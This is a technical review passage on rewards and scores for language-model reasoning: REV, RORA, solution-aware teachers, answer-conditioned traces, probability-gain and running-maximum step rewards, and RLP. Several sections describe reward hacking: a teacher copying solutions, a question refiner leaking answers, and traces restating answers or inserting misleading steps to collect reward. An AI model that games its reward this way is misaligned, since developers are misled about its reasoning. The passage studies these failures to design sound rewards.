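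The score uses conditional V-information, a variant of a standard quantity in information theory. Ordinary mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another to a reader with unlimited computing power. An encrypted solution would reveal everything to such a reader and nothing to anyone else. V-information instead counts only what some model in a chosen family $\mathcal{V}$ can extract. The conditional version counts only what that model couldn't already get from a baseline text:

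$$\text{conditional V-information} = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R, B)$$

In this formula, $Y$ is the answer, $R$ is the rationale and $B$ is the baseline text, which in REV is the vacuous rationale. Each $H_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the uncertainty that remains for the best model in the family:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[b](y)\big]$$

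The term $f[b](y)$ is the probability that model $f$ assigns to the correct answer $y$ when given $b$. Its negative logarithm is 0 when this probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls.

To apply this, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a language model called T5. One copy, $g'$, learned to predict the answer from the vacuous rationale, and the other, $g$, learned to predict it from both rationales. The score for a single rationale is the difference between their log-probabilities:

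$$\mathrm{REV} = \log g[r,b](y) - \log g'[b](y)$$

For the train problem, the vacuous rationale is "A train that leaves at 13:05 and takes 75 minutes arrives at 14:20." Suppose $g'$ gives 14:20 a probability of 0.60 after reading it. With made-up probabilities for $g$, three rationales would score as follows:

| Rationale | Probability from $g$ | REV |
|---|---|---|
| 75 minutes is 1 hour 15 minutes. 13:05 plus 1 hour is 14:05, and 15 more minutes is 14:20. | 0.90 | 0.41 |
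| The train gets in at 14:20. | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 75 minutes is 1 hour 25 minutes. | 0.30 | −0.69 |

A positive REV score means the rationale adds relevant information, zero means it adds nothing, and a negative score means it makes the answer less likely. REV doesn't measure whether the answer is right. A rationale for a wrong answer can score well if it adds new information supporting that answer, so the score has to be used alongside a measure of accuracy.

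Chen and colleagues tested REV on ECQA, a set of commonsense questions with human-written rationales. REV, LAS and a similar accuracy-based score called RQ all ranked the human rationales highest. LAS and RQ also gave high scores to vacuous rationales, while REV gave them low scores. These low scores are weak evidence for REV, because its formula almost guarantees them. In a more demanding test, REV also gave low scores to sentences that mentioned the answer but had nothing to do with the question. Chen and colleagues also report that REV agreed with human judgements better than the older scores did.

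### RORA's objection

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) argued in *RORA* that REV's baseline doesn't solve leakage. The vacuous rationale contains the answer, so a good evaluator can often read it off with near certainty. If $g'$ gives the answer, 14:20, a probability of 0.98, even a perfect rationale can't score more than $\log(1/0.98)$, or about 0.02.

Their alternative compares the rationale with the question alone, but first makes the evaluator ignore the parts of the rationale that leak the answer. It has three stages:

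1. A very small model learns to predict the answer from the rationale alone. It is too weak to follow reasoning, so it relies on giveaway words. An attribution method then estimates how much each word contributed to its predictions, and words above a threshold count as leaks.
2. A second model rewrites the leaking passages once for each possible answer, while the correct label stays the same. For a true-or-false question, one copy might contain "The answer is True" and another "The answer is False", both with the label True.
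3. The evaluator trains on all the copies, with a penalty if its predictions would need different adjustments for different copies. Because the giveaway words no longer match the label, the evaluator learns to ignore them.

The RORA score is the evaluator's log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a baseline model that sees only the question.

Jiang and colleagues tested the scores on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that take several steps to answer. For the question of whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the human rationale is that he is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. They compared this rationale with three others: the same facts plus "The answer is True", that sentence alone, and a vacuous rationale. A good score should be about the same for the facts with or without the added sentence, and much lower for the two empty rationales.

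| Score | Human facts | Facts plus stated answer | Vacuous rationale | Stated answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| RORA without leak removal | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| RQ | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |

The scores have different scales, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. RORA is the only score that ranks both sets of facts above both empty rationales. The second row shows that this is due to leak removal, because without it the score behaves like the older ones.

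RORA also ranked rationales from four language models in the same order as human raters, while REV nearly reversed the order. But RQ matched the human order too, so this result is little evidence of whether a score can handle leakage.

This is good evidence for RORA on true-or-false questions. The method is harder to apply to mathematics, because it needs an edited copy for every possible answer and a numerical answer can take any value. It also needs a newly trained evaluator for each new set of rationales, which would take a lot of compute during reinforcement learning because the model's writing changes with every update.

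RORA is the most direct development of REV. Later training methods also measure the log-probability a model assigns to a known answer after reading some text, but they use a fixed model that needs no retraining. Some use this measurement to score reasoning from models that don't see the answer, as in probability-gain rewards, while others score reasoning from a model that is shown the answer before it writes.

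### Rewarding a teacher that sees the solution

Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, trained a teacher model that reads a question and its solution, then writes a step-by-step explanation connecting the two. The reward comes from a second model, the student. The program puts the explanation where the student's reasoning would go, between the question and the solution, and computes the student's probability for every token.

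The first part of the reward measures how well the student can predict the solution after reading the explanation:

$$r^{\mathrm{SS}} = \mathrm{avg}\{\log \pi_s(s \mid t, q)\} + \alpha \min\{\log \pi_s(s \mid t, q)\}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $t$ is the explanation, $s$ is the solution and $\pi_s$ is the student. The average and the minimum run over the solution's tokens. The minimum is needed because, in a long solution, a single token to which the student still assigns a very low probability may barely change the average.

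On its own, this term rewards copying. If the explanation contains the whole solution, the student can predict the solution by repeating what it has just read. The second part of the reward therefore looks at the explanation itself:

$$r^{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathrm{avg}\{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_s)\} + \alpha \max\{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_s)\}$$

The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how much two probability distributions differ. At each token of the explanation, it compares the next-token probabilities of the teacher, $\pi_\theta$, which has seen the solution, with those of the student, which has seen only the question and the explanation so far. The divergence is large when the teacher confidently writes something that the student wouldn't have expected. The full reward is

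$$r = r^{\mathrm{SS}} - \lambda\, r^{\mathrm{KL}}$$

with $\lambda = 3$ and $\alpha = 0.01$. Cetin and colleagues chose these values to give the components similar sizes at the start of training.

The train problem shows why copying scores badly. Suppose the explanation is "So the train arrives at 14:20", and count each word as one token. Just before the last word, the teacher gives 14:20 a probability of 0.95 because it has seen the solution. The student hasn't worked anything out yet and gives it 0.02. Treating every other word as a single alternative, the divergence at that point is

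$$0.95\log\frac{0.95}{0.02} + 0.05\log\frac{0.05}{0.98} \approx 3.52$$

If the other five words contribute zero, the average is 0.59 and the maximum term adds 0.04. Multiplying the sum by $\lambda$ gives a penalty of about 1.87. The first part of the reward can't offset this penalty because it is a log-probability, which is never above 0.

If the explanation instead works through the addition and ends "14:05 plus 15 minutes is 14:20", the teacher might give 14:20 a probability of 0.98 and the student 0.95, so the divergence at that word is only 0.01. The divergence at the same final word is hundreds of times larger in the bare announcement, a difference an overlap score can't detect.

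Without the maximum term, the teacher could hide a copied answer, or any other unexplained jump, by writing a longer explanation. If the teacher states the answer at the start and then writes 200 words, the average divergence falls to about 0.02, but the maximum term still adds 0.04.

The same term can also discourage good reasoning, because the student may assign as low a probability to a clever step as to a copied answer, and the KL divergence doesn't distinguish between them. With a large $\lambda$, the teacher would tend to avoid unusual but valid ideas, or to spend many words preparing for them.

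#### Results

After a short round of supervised training to learn the format, the 7-billion-parameter teacher was trained with GRPO for 125 steps on fewer than 17,000 mathematics and coding problems. Its reward fell by one point if it omitted the required tags or ran past 16,384 tokens. Cetin and colleagues then trained new 7-billion-parameter students on its explanations and tested them on two sets of mathematics problems, AIME 2024 and MATH-500, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

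| Student's training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 39.2 |
| Traces from DeepSeek-R1, tidied by another model | 46.6 |
| Explanations from the full reward | 49.5 |
| Explanations from the reward without minimum and maximum | 47.4 |
| Explanations from the reward without the KL term | 34.1 |

Without the KL term, the teacher learned to repeat the solution. In one example, the problem is to find how many sheets of paper a double-sided document of $N$ pages needs, and the explanation copies the solution almost verbatim, including its headings and code. Training on such explanations lowered the student's MATH-500 score from 74.2 to 63.8. Without the minimum and maximum, explanations grew to almost twice the length of the DeepSeek-R1 traces and included steps that repeated each other in different words.

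The effect of the KL term is large enough to be convincing, but the advantage over DeepSeek-R1 traces is less certain. On AIME, the advantage is one extra correct answer out of 30 problems, with each problem attempted once. Most of the difference comes from GPQA, where the score rose from 37.8 to 42.4.

Cetin and colleagues also tested the reward without using it for reinforcement learning. They sampled 16 explanations per problem from the teacher before its reinforcement learning and ranked them by reward. They then trained one student on all the top-ranked explanations, another on the second-ranked ones, and so on. Reward rank and student performance correlated at more than 0.89, and the top-ranked explanations gave 90% of the improvement from the DeepSeek-R1 traces. The reward can therefore also be used as a filter, which gives the teacher no chance to learn to exploit it.

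A high reward doesn't make an explanation faithful, since the teacher had the solution all along.

### Training on traces written with the answer in view

Many training pipelines show a model the answer without any such penalty. In a common procedure, the model tries each problem, and the pipeline keeps the traces that reach the right answer. When the model fails a problem, the pipeline gives it the answer and has it write a trace that leads to it. Traces written this way pass a correctness check automatically.

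Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, measured the harm from training a model on reasoning written with the answer already known. They had the model Qwen3-8B write reasoning traces for 935 mathematics problems under two prompts. One prompt showed only the problem, and the other also showed the answer and asked for reasoning that arrived at it. They kept only correct traces and trained a copy of the model on each set.

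| Test | Trained on traces written without the answer | Trained on traces written with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school-level) | 95.4 | 90.5 |
| MATH-500 | 95.1 | 78.9 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7 | 44.4 |

The original model scored 95.2 on MATH-500. Training it on its own unaided traces barely changed that score, while training it on traces written with the answer in view lowered it sharply. The traces written with the answer in view were shorter on average, but length didn't cause the drop. When Lee and colleagues cut the unaided traces to matching lengths, the model trained on them still scored 95.0.

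Their main measure of copying is the answer-first rate, the share of traces that state the correct answer within the first 20% of the reasoning. It was 26.6% for the unaided traces and 47.4% for the others. Since unaided traces also sometimes state the answer early, an early answer isn't proof of copying, and the difference between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone.

Two further experiments suggest that the early answer is the main cause. Lee and colleagues first divided the answer-aware traces by when the answer appeared. Training on the 438 answer-first traces gave a MATH-500 score of 64.2, compared with 86.2 for the other 497. The two sets covered different problems, but training on unaided traces for the same problems gave 94.0 and 94.8, so the choice of problems doesn't explain the difference.

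They then deleted the line in each answer-first trace where the answer first appeared. Removing this line, typically about 1.4% of the text, raised the score from 64.2 to 88.8. Few results show the harm of restatement so directly, because the rest of each trace stayed the same.

The instruction also mattered more than the presence of the answer. With the answer still in the prompt, telling the model to derive the result from scratch and reveal it only at the end reduced the loss from 16.2 points to 4.3 and the answer-first rate to 36.0%. Lee and colleagues say this recovered about two-thirds of the loss, though these figures give 73%. Two more neutral instructions reduced the loss to 1.3 and 0.7 points. A developer who has to show the model the answer can therefore avoid most of the loss by changing the instruction.

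The models trained on answer-aware traces also learned to state their own final answer early. On test problems, where no answer was available, they did this in 48.7% of traces, compared with 36.5% for the models trained on unaided traces. They also wrote longer traces and more often failed to finish within the token limit.

Across eight models, the increase in the answer-first rate had a correlation of 0.96 with the loss in accuracy. A developer could measure the increase on a small sample before training anything. But eight models from four families are limited evidence for a general rule, and Lee and colleagues excluded a ninth because both of its trained versions wrote endless loops.

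The harm extended to programming, with a loss of about 9 points, but not to multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science. When the answer was given as a hint only for failed problems, as is common, Qwen3-8B lost 4.0 points on MATH-500.

These results seem to conflict with those of Cetin and colleagues, whose teacher was also given the solutions but produced useful training data. The KL term probably explains much of the difference, since it heavily penalises an early answer and the students got worse without it. The starting model also matters. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, a weaker model improved from 79.6 to 82.4 even when trained on answer-aware traces, though it reached 89.7 with unaided traces.

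In one case, seeing the solution seems to help. Cetin and colleagues trained another 7-billion-parameter teacher with ordinary outcome rewards, so it had to solve the problems itself. Students that started from its traces and then went through reinforcement learning themselves scored at most 43.9, while students that started from the solution-aware teacher's explanations scored 50.5. If a model can't produce good solutions unaided, showing it the answer and penalising unexplained jumps may work better than relying on its own attempts.

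### Leaks in hints and rewritten questions

A model can leak an answer it was never shown. In *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (Zhou, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a model called the refiner rewrites a question to make it clearer, and a separate, frozen model solves the new version. The refiner earns a reward if the solver gets the right answer, so it can do well by solving the problem itself and writing the answer into the question.

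Zhou and colleagues added a penalty based on perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y^* \mid q) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\log P(y^* \mid q)\right)$$

Here $y^*$ is the correct answer, $L$ is its length in tokens, and $P$ is the probability from a judge model that reads the question $q$. The refiner incurs the penalty if the ratio of the original question's perplexity to the rewritten question's perplexity exceeds a threshold.

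Suppose the judge gives 14:20 a probability of 0.02 after reading the original train problem, which is a perplexity of 50. A clearer version, "What is 13:05 plus 1 hour 15 minutes?", might raise the probability to 0.10, for a perplexity of 10 and a ratio of 5. A version that mentions 14:20 might raise the probability to 0.90, for a ratio of 45. With a threshold of 10, only the last version would be penalized.

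The check needs only one quick pass through the judge per question and can catch paraphrased leaks. However, it measures almost the same quantity that other methods reward. A legitimately useful rewrite, such as one that converts 75 minutes to 1 hour 15 minutes, also makes the answer easier to predict. The threshold sets how much help is acceptable, and a strict one would penalize the best rewrites along with the leaks.

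Without the penalty, accuracy on validation problems rose quickly during training and then declined, which Zhou and colleagues interpret as reward hacking. Removing the penalty lowered final scores by only 0.6 to 2.2 points across three solvers and two mathematics tests.

Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write hints instead. It lists up to ten ideas for a problem, and a frozen 32-billion-parameter model uses them in its attempts. The share of hard problems that the larger model solved at least once in 128 attempts rose from 19.0% to 39.2%.

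The reward depends on the most successful of the ten ideas, so the smaller model could use each one to guess a different answer. This is less likely to work because training used only problems that the larger model solved less than 5% of the time, and the smaller model probably couldn't solve many of them itself. The hints also helped a 70-billion-parameter model that wasn't used in training, but that doesn't rule out leakage, since a correct answer would help any solver. Labiad and colleagues therefore treat leakage and transfer as separate questions.

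### Detecting leaked answers

Leakage can also distort tests that pass a trace to a second model. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut traces from stronger models into ten parts and showed weaker models progressively more of each trace. The weaker model had to answer immediately in one condition and could continue the reasoning first in the other.

On AIME problems, a weaker model tried to answer from partial traces written by a stronger model, and a search for the correct number located where each trace first stated the answer. Among cases where the stronger model was right and the weaker one eventually succeeded, 94.5% of the weaker model's first correct answers came at or after that point when it had to answer immediately. When it could continue the reasoning first, 88.1% came before that point. A test that demands an immediate answer can therefore mostly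 measure whether the trace already states the answer, which is why some sufficiency tests remove the answer first. Letting the model continue the reasoning is a better test of whether the trace helps.

Simple searches don't work for every kind of answer, so Cheng and colleagues used a language model to help find leaks in multiple-choice questions and logic puzzles. The puzzle answers have many parts. On average, the weaker models that had to answer immediately first succeeded after seeing 82.8% of the parts. In 40.1% of cases, they succeeded before the complete answer had appeared, and a judge that looks only for complete answers would report no leak in those cases.

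A reliability check should test the same task the labels are used for. Cheng and colleagues manually inspected 50 labels from a language model and agreed with 42, but those labels described what kind of help a trace gave before the answer appeared, so the result doesn't show how well a model finds leaks. Lee and colleagues compared their usual answer search with a stricter one, and the two gave the same result on 98.9% of traces. The answer-first rate therefore doesn't depend much on the matching rule, but both searches could miss the same paraphrase.

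Building on the synthetic rationales from Jiang and colleagues, a developer can test the judge more directly by inserting leaks into traces that people have confirmed to be clean, then counting how many it finds. Some leaks should state the answer plainly ("the train arrives at 14:20"), some should paraphrase it ("twenty past two"), and some should give only part of it ("just after two"). The untouched traces show how often the judge raises a false alarm, and they should include derivations that properly end with the answer.

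## Rewarding steps that make the correct answer more likely

A developer who knows the correct answer to a problem can use it to score the reasoning of a model that hasn't seen the answer. After each reasoning step, a scoring model, usually the same model that is being trained, computes how probable the correct answer has become. A step earns a reward if it raises this probability. Most restatement leaves the probability unchanged and so earns nothing.

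### Probability gain

The reward for step $k$ is the log-probability of the reference answer after the step minus its log-probability before the step:

$$g_k = \log p(y^* \mid q, s_1,\dots,s_k) - \log p(y^* \mid q, s_1,\dots,s_{k-1})$$

Here $q$ is the question, $s_1,\dots,s_k$ are the steps so far, $y^*$ is the reference answer and $p$ is the scorer's probability. Many papers call this difference information gain, which is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. The program places the reference answer after the unfinished trace and reads off the scorer's probability for each answer token, so the scorer doesn't have to generate any text.

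Suppose a model gives 14:20 a probability of 0.05 when it has read only the train problem, and then writes four steps:

| Step | Probability of 14:20 afterwards | Gain in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 75 minutes is 1 hour 15 minutes. | 0.20 | 1.39 |
| 2. So the journey takes an hour and a quarter. | 0.20 | 0 |
| 3. 13:05 plus 1 hour 15 minutes is 14:20. | 0.98 | 1.59 |
| 4. The train arrives at 14:20. | 0.98 | 0 |

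Steps 2 and 4 are restatement, and both score zero even though step 2 uses new words. An overlap score would have missed it.

The gains add up to 2.98, the log-probability at the end minus the log-probability at the start. The intermediate values cancel, so the total doesn't depend on the steps in between. A trace consisting only of "The train arrives at 14:20" would raise the probability from 0.05 to 0.98 in one step and also score 2.98. The individual gains can therefore show where a trace made progress, but their sum is the same for a derivation as for a trace that only states the answer.

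Some evidence suggests that the gains identify important steps. *PACR* (2025) reports that traces with correct answers have a higher proportion of steps with positive gains than traces with wrong answers. A language model that judged which of two steps was more critical chose the one with the larger gain more often than chance. In one algebra problem, the step that introduced Vieta's formulas, which relate a polynomial's roots to its coefficients, had a gain of 4.83.

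A low gain is harder to interpret. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) treats a low average gain as a likely sign of redundant reasoning, while *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (2024) found that human annotators tended to mark steps with low gains as incorrect. Both readings are plausible, so distinguishing repetition from error requires a second test.

How much a step appears to contribute also depends on the scale. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* measures the reduction in perplexity, which for a one-token answer is 1 divided by its probability. In the train example, perplexity falls by 15 at step 1 and by 4 at step 3. On the plain probability scale, step 1 adds 0.15 and step 3 adds 0.78. On a log scale, the two steps are nearly equal because each multiplies the probability by between 4 and 5.

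### Confidence in a wrong answer

A developer without a reference answer can reward falling entropy instead. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible answers:

$$H = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$$

Entropy is high when the model is undecided and close to zero when it is nearly certain, whether or not it is right. Suppose the model gives 14:20 and 14:25 probabilities of 0.30 each and 14:30 a probability of 0.40. It then writes "75 minutes is 1 hour 20 minutes", and the probabilities become 0.02, 0.96 and 0.02. Entropy falls from 1.09 to 0.20, so a reward for reducing entropy gives this mistaken step 0.89. The step's probability gain, measured in log probability, is −2.71, because the probability of the correct answer, 14:20, falls from 0.30 to 0.02.

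Some rewards use the trend in entropy over a whole trace, but a steady fall can just as easily lead to a wrong answer. Another approach uses the same log-probabilities to measure how close each unfinished trace is to its own final answer, and rewards traces that stay close throughout. Anyone trying to reduce restatement would have a further problem with this reward, because a trace that states its answer in the first line and repeats it would score very well.

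In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) review earlier work and conclude that rewards without a reference answer generally can't outperform rewards based on correctness and tend to lead to reward hacking or less varied responses.

Even with a reference answer, a step can earn a gain for the wrong reason. "The answer will be a time on the 24-hour clock" might double the probability of 14:20 from 0.05 to 0.10, for a gain of 0.69, just by settling the format. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting the average gain for $M$ wrong answers $\tilde{y}_m$:

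$$r = \Delta(y^*) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Delta(\tilde{y}_m)$$

Here $\Delta(y)$ is the change in the log-probability of answer $y$ that the step produces. If the sentence about the clock also doubles the probability of 14:25 and the other wrong times, the reward is zero. The paper uses these scores to train a process reward model, a separate model that scores steps, but the same correction would work in a direct reward. The correction needs plausible wrong answers, and each one adds a scoring pass.

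### The step that states the answer

In the train example, step 3, which first states the answer, gets the largest share of the reward, about 53%. That seems fair because step 3 does the addition. If the model had to answer after step 2, it would output 14:20 only one time in five.

If step 3 had instead been "I'd guess 14:20," the probability would still rise from 0.20 to 0.98, because a model that has just read an answer tends to repeat it. The gain would again be 1.59, even though the trace would give no reason for the answer.

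The two kinds of step differ when averaged over many attempts. If the model guesses from its own beliefs, it names 14:20 one time in five and a wrong time otherwise. Say that a wrong guess lowers the probability of 14:20 to 0.01, a gain of −3.00. The average gain from guessing is then

$$0.2 \times 1.59 + 0.8 \times (-3.00) \approx -2.08$$

A guess of this kind can't raise the average probability of the right answer, and because the logarithm falls steeply at low probabilities, the average gain is negative. A calculation that succeeds nine times in ten has a positive average gain (about 1.13 with the same numbers). Plain probability gain therefore discourages guessing over training, even though it rewards each lucky guess in full.

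A limit on how much a step can raise the answer's probability wouldn't separate the two. Zhou and colleagues treat a sudden rise in the answer's predictability as a sign of leakage, which makes sense for a rewritten question because the rewrite isn't supposed to solve the problem. But a reasoning trace is supposed to solve it, and the useful first step above raises the probability by almost as large a factor as stating the answer does.

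Finer steps are more informative. If the model writes "13:05 plus 1 hour is 14:05, and there are 15 minutes left", the probability of 14:20 might already reach 0.90. Stating the answer then adds only 0.09 nats, and the rest of the gain goes to the working. A large gain at a line that only states the answer means the model either guessed or worked out the answer without writing down the steps, and neither helps a reader.

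*P2S* (2026) uses a worked reference solution to reduce the dependence on the final answer. For every step except the last, it measures how much the trace so far helps the model predict some remaining part of that solution:

$$r(z_i) = \max_t\big[\log \pi_\theta(s_t \mid q, p_i) - \log \pi_\theta(s_t \mid q, p_{\text{masked}})\big]$$

In this formula, $p_i$ is the trace up to step $z_i$, $s_t$ is the part of the solution from position $t$ onwards, and $p_{\text{masked}}$ is a masked version of the trace. Subtracting the second term removes credit for text that was easy to predict anyway. The final step's score is the log-probability of the answer. The reward gives credit for moving towards a derivation, but it probably undervalues a correct method that differs from the reference.

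### Running-maximum rules

If the developer replaces negative gains with zero, a model could earn more reward by repeatedly writing misleading steps and then correcting them. Suppose a misleading step lowers the probability of the correct answer from 0.20 to 0.05, and a correction raises it back to 0.20. The natural log of the probability changes by −1.39 and then by +1.39, so the two steps together gain nothing, but the model would still be rewarded for the second.

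Two 2026 methods prevent this by rewarding a step only if it takes the answer's log-probability above its highest previous value:

$$\Delta_k = \max\Big(0,\ \ell_k - \max_{j<k}\ell_j\Big), \qquad \ell_k = \frac{1}{|y^*|}\log p(y^* \mid q, s_1,\dots,s_k)$$

Dividing by the answer's length in tokens, $|y^*|$, keeps long answers from having larger scores just because they are long. Under this rule, a model earns no reward for repeating the answer later, or for making the correct answer less likely and then restoring its likelihood.

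The rule's drawback is that it no longer penalises wrong guesses. In the earlier example, the average reward for guessing rises from −2.08 to 0.32. Careful calculation still earns more, at 1.43, but penalising wrong guesses now requires a check on correctness, which both methods include.

#### Stepwise penalization

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, combine the running maximum with a length penalty. They cut each trace into steps of about 350 tokens, with at most 25 steps. The reward for a step is

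$$r_k = \Delta_k - P\,w_k$$

where $P$ is a penalty that applies only when the response is longer than the median correct response to the same question, and $w_k$ is the step's share of it. Steps with small or negative gains take larger shares. The program normalises these rewards across the correct responses, and each token gets the sum for its own step and all later ones, multiplied by 0.3. This is added to the usual GRPO advantage if the answer is correct.

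Applying the method to the train example shows how much it discourages restatement. Assume that the response incurs no length penalty, that the other correct responses have the same step rewards, and that half the group is correct, so the outcome advantage is +1:

| Step | Reward | Normalised reward | Sum from this step on | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Convert minutes | 1.39 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
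| 2. Repeat the conversion | 0 | −1.00 | −0.86 | 0.74 |
| 3. Add the times | 1.59 | 1.13 | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| 4. Repeat the answer | 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.70 |

The two repetitions get smaller advantages than the two useful steps, but their advantages are still positive. Training therefore still reinforces the repetitions, though less strongly, which is one reason Li and colleagues need the length penalty.

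They trained two reasoning models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on about 40,000 mathematics problems. On five mathematics tests, average accuracy for the smaller model rose from 47.7% to 53.4%, while average length fell from 9,775 tokens to 3,486. The larger model improved from 64.2% to 66.8% and its responses became about half as long. Variants of the reward on the smaller model show what each part contributed:

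| Reward | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 47.7 | 9,775 |
| Step rewards without the outcome reward | 45.4 | 4,004 |
| Correctness with one length penalty for the whole response | 48.6 | 4,251 |
| Correctness and probability gain, no length penalty | 52.5 | 5,726 |
| Correctness and probability gain, penalty spread evenly | 53.4 | 4,676 |
| Full method | 53.4 | 3,486 |

Rewarding probability gain alone made the model worse than it was before training. Rewarding it together with correctness seems to have helped considerably, and using the gains to distribute the length penalty removed another quarter of the tokens without reducing accuracy.

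Before training, only 4% of steps had a gain above 0.5, and long traces had a smaller share of such steps than short ones. After training, the distribution shifted towards positive gains. Because the reward was the gain itself, this shift shows that the optimisation worked but isn't independent evidence that the traces became more informative to a reader.

#### Process-outcome credit

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models*, first released as *Discovering Process-Outcome Credit in Multi-Step LLM Reasoning*, use the same running maximum but have the model label its own steps. They add up the step rewards, and the sum simplifies to the best score minus the starting score:

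$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\Delta_k = \max_{0\le j\le K}\ell_j - \ell_0$$

The program normalises this total within the group and applies the result to every reasoning token in the trace. A step that restates the answer therefore gets the same process advantage as the step that derived it, even though the method computes a score for each step and the restatement adds nothing to the total.

Training also uses rewards for a correct answer and the right format, and a small supervised term that imitates correct responses. With models of 3 billion parameters trained and tested on the same kind of task, the full method beat outcome-only GRPO on all eight datasets, by 2.2 points on GSM8K and by 11 points on two sets of science questions. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues trained on general web-derived questions and averaged the results of four text benchmarks:

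| Training, 3-billion-parameter model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.1 |
| Log-probability of the answer after the full trace | 60.5 |
| Running maximum and format only | 63.0 |
| Correctness and format | 63.9 |
| Full method | 65.1 |

On a model with 7 billion parameters, the full method scored 73.5, compared with 70.8 for rewarding correctness and format. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences could be chance.

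Wang and colleagues attribute the gain over the full-trace score to locating progress at particular steps. This explanation is doubtful because the process advantage covers the whole trace. The two scores should rank traces differently only when the answer's probability ends below its peak. A variant that assigned credit to individual steps scored 64.4, slightly below the 64.9 of its closest counterpart.

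### Reasoning before the next word

Probability gain doesn't require questions with marked answers, because in ordinary text the next word can serve as the reference. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, use this to train reasoning during pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. The model reads part of a document, writes a thought, and then predicts the next token. The reward is

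$$r(c_t) = \log\frac{p_\theta(x_t \mid c_t, x_{<t})}{\bar{p}_\phi(x_t \mid x_{<t})}$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the text so far, $c_t$ is the thought and $x_t$ is the actual next token. The baseline $\bar{p}_\phi$ predicts the same token without a thought. It is a slowly moving average of the model's past parameters: after each update, it keeps 99.9% of its old value and takes 0.1% from the current model. A thought that only repeats the preceding text should earn little, because the baseline has read that text too.

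Training with RLP on a billion tokens raised Qwen3-1.7B-Base's average score on a set of mathematics and science tests from 30.3 to 36.0. Ordinary pretraining on the same tokens raised it to 30.9. The RLP model's lead shrank but remained after both models went through supervised training and RLVR, when it averaged 42.5 and the other model averaged 39.9.

Generating thoughts takes far more computation than reading text, so Hatamizadeh and colleagues also compared the methods at equal compute. On a different average, RLP scored 43.4 with 170 million tokens, while ordinary pretraining scored 38.0 with 6 billion, about 35 times as much data. This result is better evidence for RLP than the comparison by tokens.

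Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, a 12-billion-parameter model, improved from 42.8 to 61.3 after RLP on 250 million tokens. Further training narrowed the gap, with the RLP model scoring 68.1 and the model without RLP scoring 65.3. On science questions answered by sampling, the RLP model was two points behind. Much of the initial gain may have been skill the model would have gained in later training anyway.

#### What the baseline changes

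Hatamizadeh and colleagues argue that the baseline's lag helps prevent reward hacking. But they sample several thoughts for each position and calculate the advantage by subtracting the group's average reward:

$$A^{(i)} = \frac{G}{G-1}\big(r(c_t^{(i)}) - \bar{r}\big)$$

All $G$ thoughts share one baseline value, so it appears in both $r(c_t^{(i)})$ and $\bar{r}$ and cancels. As the formulas stand, the update would be identical if the reward were the log-probability of the next token after the thought. The baseline is still useful for checking whether thinking helps. Even if every thought in a group makes the prediction worse, the least harmful ones get positive advantages.

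The starting score in Wang and colleagues' total cancels in the same way, so when whole traces are compared within a group, rewarding the gain in log-probability is the same as rewarding the log-probability itself.

A baseline matters when it varies between traces or multiplies the reward. For questions about images, Wang and colleagues score the answer with the real image and again with a blank one, and scale down the reward if the two scores are similar. This raised the 3-billion-parameter model's average across four visual benchmarks from 56.1 to 59.0, though its score fell slightly on one of them.

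IG-Search, a method for models that look up documents, also uses a counterfactual baseline, which is an estimate of how likely the answer would have been if something had gone differently. Suppose a model finds a timetable and the probability of the correct answer, 14:20, rises from 0.05 to 0.90. If an unrelated page would have raised it to 0.10, perhaps by prompting the model to answer with a time, the fair credit for finding the timetable is $\log(0.90/0.10)$, or 2.20, rather than $\log(0.90/0.05)$, or 2.89.

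### Short answers and long ones

Kwiatkowski and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of rewards based on the probability of a reference answer. Because the starting score cancels, their results also apply to whole-trace probability gains. They compared these rewards for a trace $z$ written in response to a prompt $x$:

| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Correctness | 1 if the sampled answer matches $y^*$, otherwise 0 |
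| Probability | $\pi(y^* \mid x,z)$ |
| Average probability | mean of the probabilities of the tokens in $y^*$ |
| Log-probability | $\log \pi(y^* \mid x,z)$ |
| Average log-probability | $\frac{1}{\lvert y^*\rvert}\log \pi(y^* \mid x,z)$ |
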